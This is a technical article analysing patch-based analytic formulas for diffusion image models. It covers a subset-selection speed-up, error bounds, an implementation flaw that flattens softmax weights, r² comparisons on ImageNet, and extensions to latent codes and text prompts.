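At every sampling step, a patch formula compares the noisy image with the whole training set. In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models*, Lukoianov derived one such formula from pixel correlations. Shang and colleagues found that one step with this formula took 2.8 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 111 seconds on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images. At that rate, generating an ImageNet image in 100 steps takes about three hours.

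Many of these comparisons are unnecessary. At low noise, nearly all the posterior weight falls on a few images. At high noise, the weight is spread widely, so a random sample of images has almost the same average as the full set. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 random images were enough for good high-noise estimates, whereas 10 gave blurred superpositions.

Shang and colleagues therefore choose a new subset at each step, in two stages:

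1. They shrink the noisy image and the N training images to a quarter of their width and height, which leaves a sixteenth of the values to compare. The nearest training images become candidates. Their number rises from N/10 at the highest noise level to N/4 at the lowest.
2. They compare the candidates with the noisy image at full size and keep the nearest. The number kept falls from N/10 to N/20.

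The patch formula then runs on the remaining images. For CIFAR-10, there are 5,000 at the start of sampling and 2,500 at the end. The candidate pool they come from grows as the noise falls, because missing the closest match does the most damage at low noise.

On AFHQ, the time per step fell from 24.9 to 0.35 seconds, a 71-fold speed-up, compared with 17-fold on CelebA-HQ and 42-fold on ImageNet. The AFHQ figure is probably partly due to an unusually slow baseline. The full search took four times as long on AFHQ as on CelebA-HQ, although the images are the same size and AFHQ has about half as many. Running the formula on a twentieth of the images would by itself explain at most a 20-fold speed-up.

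### How much error the subset can cause

Shang and colleagues prove a bound on the error for the optimal denoiser. Discarding images causes an error of at most 2R times the posterior weight of the discarded images, where R is the length of the longest training image as a list of pixel values. Each discarded image has at most exp(−Δ) times the weight of the nearest image, so

$$\text{error}\le 2R\,(N-k)\,e^{-\Delta},\qquad \Delta=\frac{d_{k+1}^2-d_1^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

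Here k is the number of images kept, d₁ is the distance from the noisy image to the nearest training image, and d_{k+1} is the distance to the nearest discarded image. As the noise falls, Δ grows and the bound shrinks exponentially.

The bound gives no guarantee at high noise. Two weighted averages of training images are never more than 2R apart, so the bound is informative only when Δ exceeds ln(N − k), which is 10.8 for CIFAR-10 at the end of sampling. An upper limit on an error can't show that the error is large, so the bound doesn't prove that high noise requires many images, although Shang and colleagues say it does.

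The selection step creates a further problem for patch formulas. It compares whole images, so it can discard an image that contains the best match for one patch but has a different overall layout. Shang and colleagues add a term for this mismatch and argue that it is close to zero because images that match in detail usually also match in outline, but they do not derive a bound for it.

### Scores on ImageNet

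The subset method made it practical to test how well Lukoianov's formula matches a network from Karras and colleagues on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels. With 10 sampling steps, the average r² over 128 seeds was 0.46 without class labels and 0.49 with them. With 100 steps, the averages rose to 0.51 and 0.58.

The fairest comparison with small datasets uses the scores against other networks from Karras and colleagues, also at 10 steps.

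| Dataset | r² | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two networks | 0.65 and 0.67 | 0.020 and 0.018 |
| AFHQ, two networks | 0.59 and 0.60 | 0.024 and 0.023 |
| ImageNet, without labels | 0.46 | 0.039 |
| ImageNet, with labels | 0.49 | 0.031 |

The formula predicts the ImageNet network clearly less well than the others. ImageNet also has far more varied pictures and a different network, so this result doesn't show that patch formulas get worse as datasets grow. Niedoba and colleagues warn that the pictures in their test datasets generally have a single subject, and that more complex content may need better formulas. A researcher could separate the effect of size from that of variety by training networks on ImageNet subsets with different numbers of images but the same mix of classes.

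Shang and colleagues also report no Wiener filter or second network on ImageNet, so there is nothing to compare the scores with. On CIFAR-10, the Wiener filter scored 0.46 and 0.47 against the two networks in the table, so a score of 0.46 may be no better than a linear filter could achieve. But if two ImageNet networks agreed with each other at only 0.7, the formula's 0.58 would be a fairly good result.

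### Flattened weights and patch collages

Shang and colleagues also found that the implementation of Lukoianov's formula does not use the exact posterior weights. Programs that compute a softmax over a large dataset work through it in batches. An exact method keeps a running total and weights each batch by the sum of its exponentials. The implementation instead averages across batches in a way that flattens the weights, which prevents a few images from dominating.

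Suppose one batch contains a patch 1,000 times more probable than everything in a second batch. With exact weights, the first batch supplies 99.9% of the estimate. In the extreme case where both batches count equally, it supplies only half, and the estimate is blurry.

Shang and colleagues ran the full search with flattened weights and with exact weights. Their subset version uses exact weights. The table gives r² on ImageNet.

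| Sampling | Flattened, all images | Exact, all images | Exact, subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps, without labels | 0.412 | 0.435 | 0.458 |
| 10 steps, with labels | 0.467 | 0.473 | 0.490 |
| 100 steps, without labels | 0.436 | 0.425 | 0.509 |
| 100 steps, with labels | 0.521 | 0.411 | 0.578 |

When it used exact weights and all the images, the formula pasted training patches together. Its pictures for the class "tench", a freshwater fish, were disjointed collages that included human hands from the training photographs. Taking more steps made these faults permanent instead of removing them.

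Kamb and Ganguli's theorem predicts such patch mosaics when the weights are exact and the steps are small enough. The flattened version blurs the mosaic, and a blur gets a higher r² than sharp detail in the wrong place.

The result weakens the claim that the formula itself predicts the network. The derivation requires exact weights, but at 100 steps with labels, the match falls from 0.52 with the flattened version to 0.41 with exact weights. In that setting, part of the match comes from a numerical shortcut that isn't in the theory.

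The problem probably affects Lukoianov's published scores less, because they come from 10-step runs. At 10 steps, exact weights did slightly better than flattened ones on ImageNet, and in the subset version they also did better on CelebA-HQ (0.836 against 0.818) and AFHQ (0.731 against 0.715). This is likely because coarse steps leave some averaging in the image even with exact weights.

Results from other groups are mixed. Niedoba and colleagues rebuilt Lukoianov's formula in a framework with exact weights and took more steps. They got 0.38 on AFHQ, whereas Shang and colleagues got 0.54 for the flattened version against the same network design. On CIFAR-10, Niedoba's group got 0.69 and Shang's got 0.60. Patch size complicates the comparison because smaller patches, like flattening, spread the weight over more images.

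### Why the subset beats the full search

The subset version approximates the full search with exact weights, so the two should score about the same, but at 100 steps with labels the subset version scores 0.58 and the full search 0.41. Shang and colleagues attribute such gains to the removal of irrelevant or harmful images. But exact weights already give irrelevant images almost no influence, and removing images from a softmax increases the weights of those that remain. If the subset kept the best match for every patch, the collages would remain. The subset must therefore leave out images that affect the full formula's output, which could happen in two ways.

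At high noise, the exact estimate is close to the mean training image. The subset is the nearest tenth of the images, not a random tenth, so its average is shifted towards the noisy image, by about 1.75 standard deviations of the data in that direction if the data are roughly Gaussian. This makes the early estimates more definite than the exact ones.

At low noise, every pixel must use the same twentieth of the training set, chosen for its resemblance to the whole picture. This choice can give all the patches up to ln 20, or 3 nats, of shared information. Patch formulas lack such information, so the mismatch that the theory treats as negligible may be why the pictures improve. Running the formula on random subsets of the same size would test this, because they would save as much time without adding shared information.

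The restriction could also encourage copying. An ImageNet class has about 1,300 images. If the same fractions apply within a class, only about 65 remain at the end of sampling, and identifying one of them takes 4.2 nats of information from a patch. Shang and colleagues do not report how close the subset version's pictures are to training images.

### Diffusion on compressed codes

A latent diffusion model uses a separately trained encoder to compress each image into a code called a latent, then runs diffusion on the latents. A decoder turns the finished latent back into an image. In *Analyzing and Improving the Training Dynamics of Diffusion Models* (2023), for example, the encoder from the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion turns a 512 by 512 pixel colour image into a 64 by 64 grid with four values at each position, reducing 786,432 numbers to 16,384.

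The mathematics of diffusion carries over if the codes take the place of the images, as *Diffusion Models* (2025), a mathematical introduction, explains. With Enc for the encoder and z now a noisy code, the optimal denoiser is

$$D^*(z;\sigma)=\sum_i w_i(z)\,\mathrm{Enc}(x_i),\qquad w_i(z)\propto\exp\!\big(-\|z-\mathrm{Enc}(x_i)\|^2/2\sigma^2\big).$$

Its samples end at the codes of training images, which the decoder turns into slightly imperfect copies. A patch formula can likewise compare patches of codes. However, several properties that made the formulas work on pixels may not hold:

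- *Distance.* Two pictures that look alike may have distant codes. Squared distance still gives the exact weights, because the noise is added to the codes, but the formula may average over different images than it would in pixel space.
- *Correlations.* The predicted patch sizes rely on the power spectrum of photographs. Codes have their own spectrum, and their channels may be correlated in ways that colours are not.
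- *Locality.* *Your Latent Mask is Wrong* (2025) reports that codes from the encoder of FLUX, another text-to-image model, resemble images, and that each position corresponds to a square patch of pixels. With eightfold compression in each direction, a 3 by 3 patch of codes covers at least 24 by 24 pixels. Consistency between neighbouring codes therefore constrains much larger structures than consistency between neighbouring pixels.

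The decoder also complicates the scoring because it isn't linear. The average of two codes generally doesn't decode to the average of the two pictures, and equal errors in two codes can cause very different errors in the pictures. A formula could match the network's codes well and its pictures badly, or the reverse, so researchers would need to report r² for both.

### Evidence from latent models

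No published test appears to give a per-sample r² for LS, ELS or Lukoianov's formula against a latent model. Three studies come close.

Wang and Vastola compared the Gaussian theory with Stable Diffusion, but only qualitatively. They found that outlines appeared before details and that each sampling path stayed close to a plane containing the seed and the finished code. Their theory predicts both. In the notation used here, it predicts a path close to

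$$z\approx \hat x+\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_T}\,z_T,$$

where x̂ is the finished code and z_T the seed at noise level σ_T. This is a weak test, because it takes the finished code from the network instead of predicting it.

In *Seeds of Structure*, Wang, Wan and colleagues predict pictures from seeds with a formula that cuts the noisy image into overlapping patches, applies a Wiener filter to each, and reassembles the results. The filter's mean and covariance come from a generic collection of patches. If patches follow a Gaussian distribution, this is the best denoiser that uses one patch at a time. With statistics computed from encoded images, the formula generated pictures with layouts similar to those a latent network produced from the same seeds.

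This supports the Gaussian account of layout in latent models, but a similar layout is a much looser match than a high r². A similar layout is also little evidence of what a network learned from its own training set. For pixel models, *Seeds of Structure* reports that networks trained on ImageNet, human faces and animal faces produce similar layouts from the same seed. Changing the coarse components of the seed greatly altered the pictures, while changing the fine ones hardly affected layout or content.

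Qiu and colleagues ran a patch formula on codes from the FLUX encoder to generate variations of a single photograph. They used patches of 7 by 7 codes, which cover about 56 by 56 pixels. Working on codes instead of pixels cut the time for a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel picture from 402 seconds to 0.65 seconds. A patch formula can therefore generate pictures in a latent space, but Qiu and colleagues did not compare its output with a trained latent network's.

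A direct test looks feasible. The latent codes for 512 by 512 ImageNet images have only a third more values than the 64 by 64 colour images that Shang and colleagues used, so their subset method should be fast enough. The test would need a Wiener filter computed from the codes as a baseline and a second latent network as a ceiling. The ceiling is likely to be high, since latent models trained on separate images produce similar pictures from the same noise.

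### Text prompts

Text-to-image models have no published per-sample test of this kind either, and the formula is harder to apply to prompts than to class labels. Given a label, it averages over the training images with that label. Few training images share an exact caption, so if the formula averaged only over images whose caption matched the prompt, it would often have a single image and copy it. For a new prompt, it would have no images to average.

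A formula for prompts therefore has to give some weight to images with related captions:

$$w_i(z,c)\propto K(c,c_i)\,\exp\!\big(-\|z-\mathrm{Enc}(x_i)\|^2/2\sigma^2\big),$$

where c is the prompt, cᵢ the caption of training image i, and K a measure of their similarity. The training data don't determine K. A researcher could take it from the model's own text encoder, but would have to check that the network generalizes between captions in the same way. Even a good K would not obviously combine concepts that never occur together in the training set.

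Many models also use classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the effect of a prompt or label. The sampler replaces the denoiser's output with

$$D(z)+g\,\big[D(z\mid c)-D(z)\big],\qquad g>1.$$

If the estimate for a pixel is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.6 with it, guidance with g = 3 gives 1.4. Pixel values range from −1 to 1, so no weighted average of training images could produce this value. Researchers can apply the same guidance to a formula's two estimates, but this multiplies any difference between the formula's errors with and without the prompt by g. They should therefore first test the formula with guidance turned off.

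Qiu and colleagues generate pictures from a formula and a text prompt, but the formula doesn't use the text. After each denoising step, they adjust the estimate to make it more similar to the prompt according to CLIP, a trained network that compares images with text. This method can change a photograph's style, but it doesn't test how a text-to-image network uses prompts.

Locality may also fail for prompts. In Bradley's test of SDXL, each word affected a wide area of the image, so a formula for such a model could still use small patches but would have to apply the whole prompt at every position.
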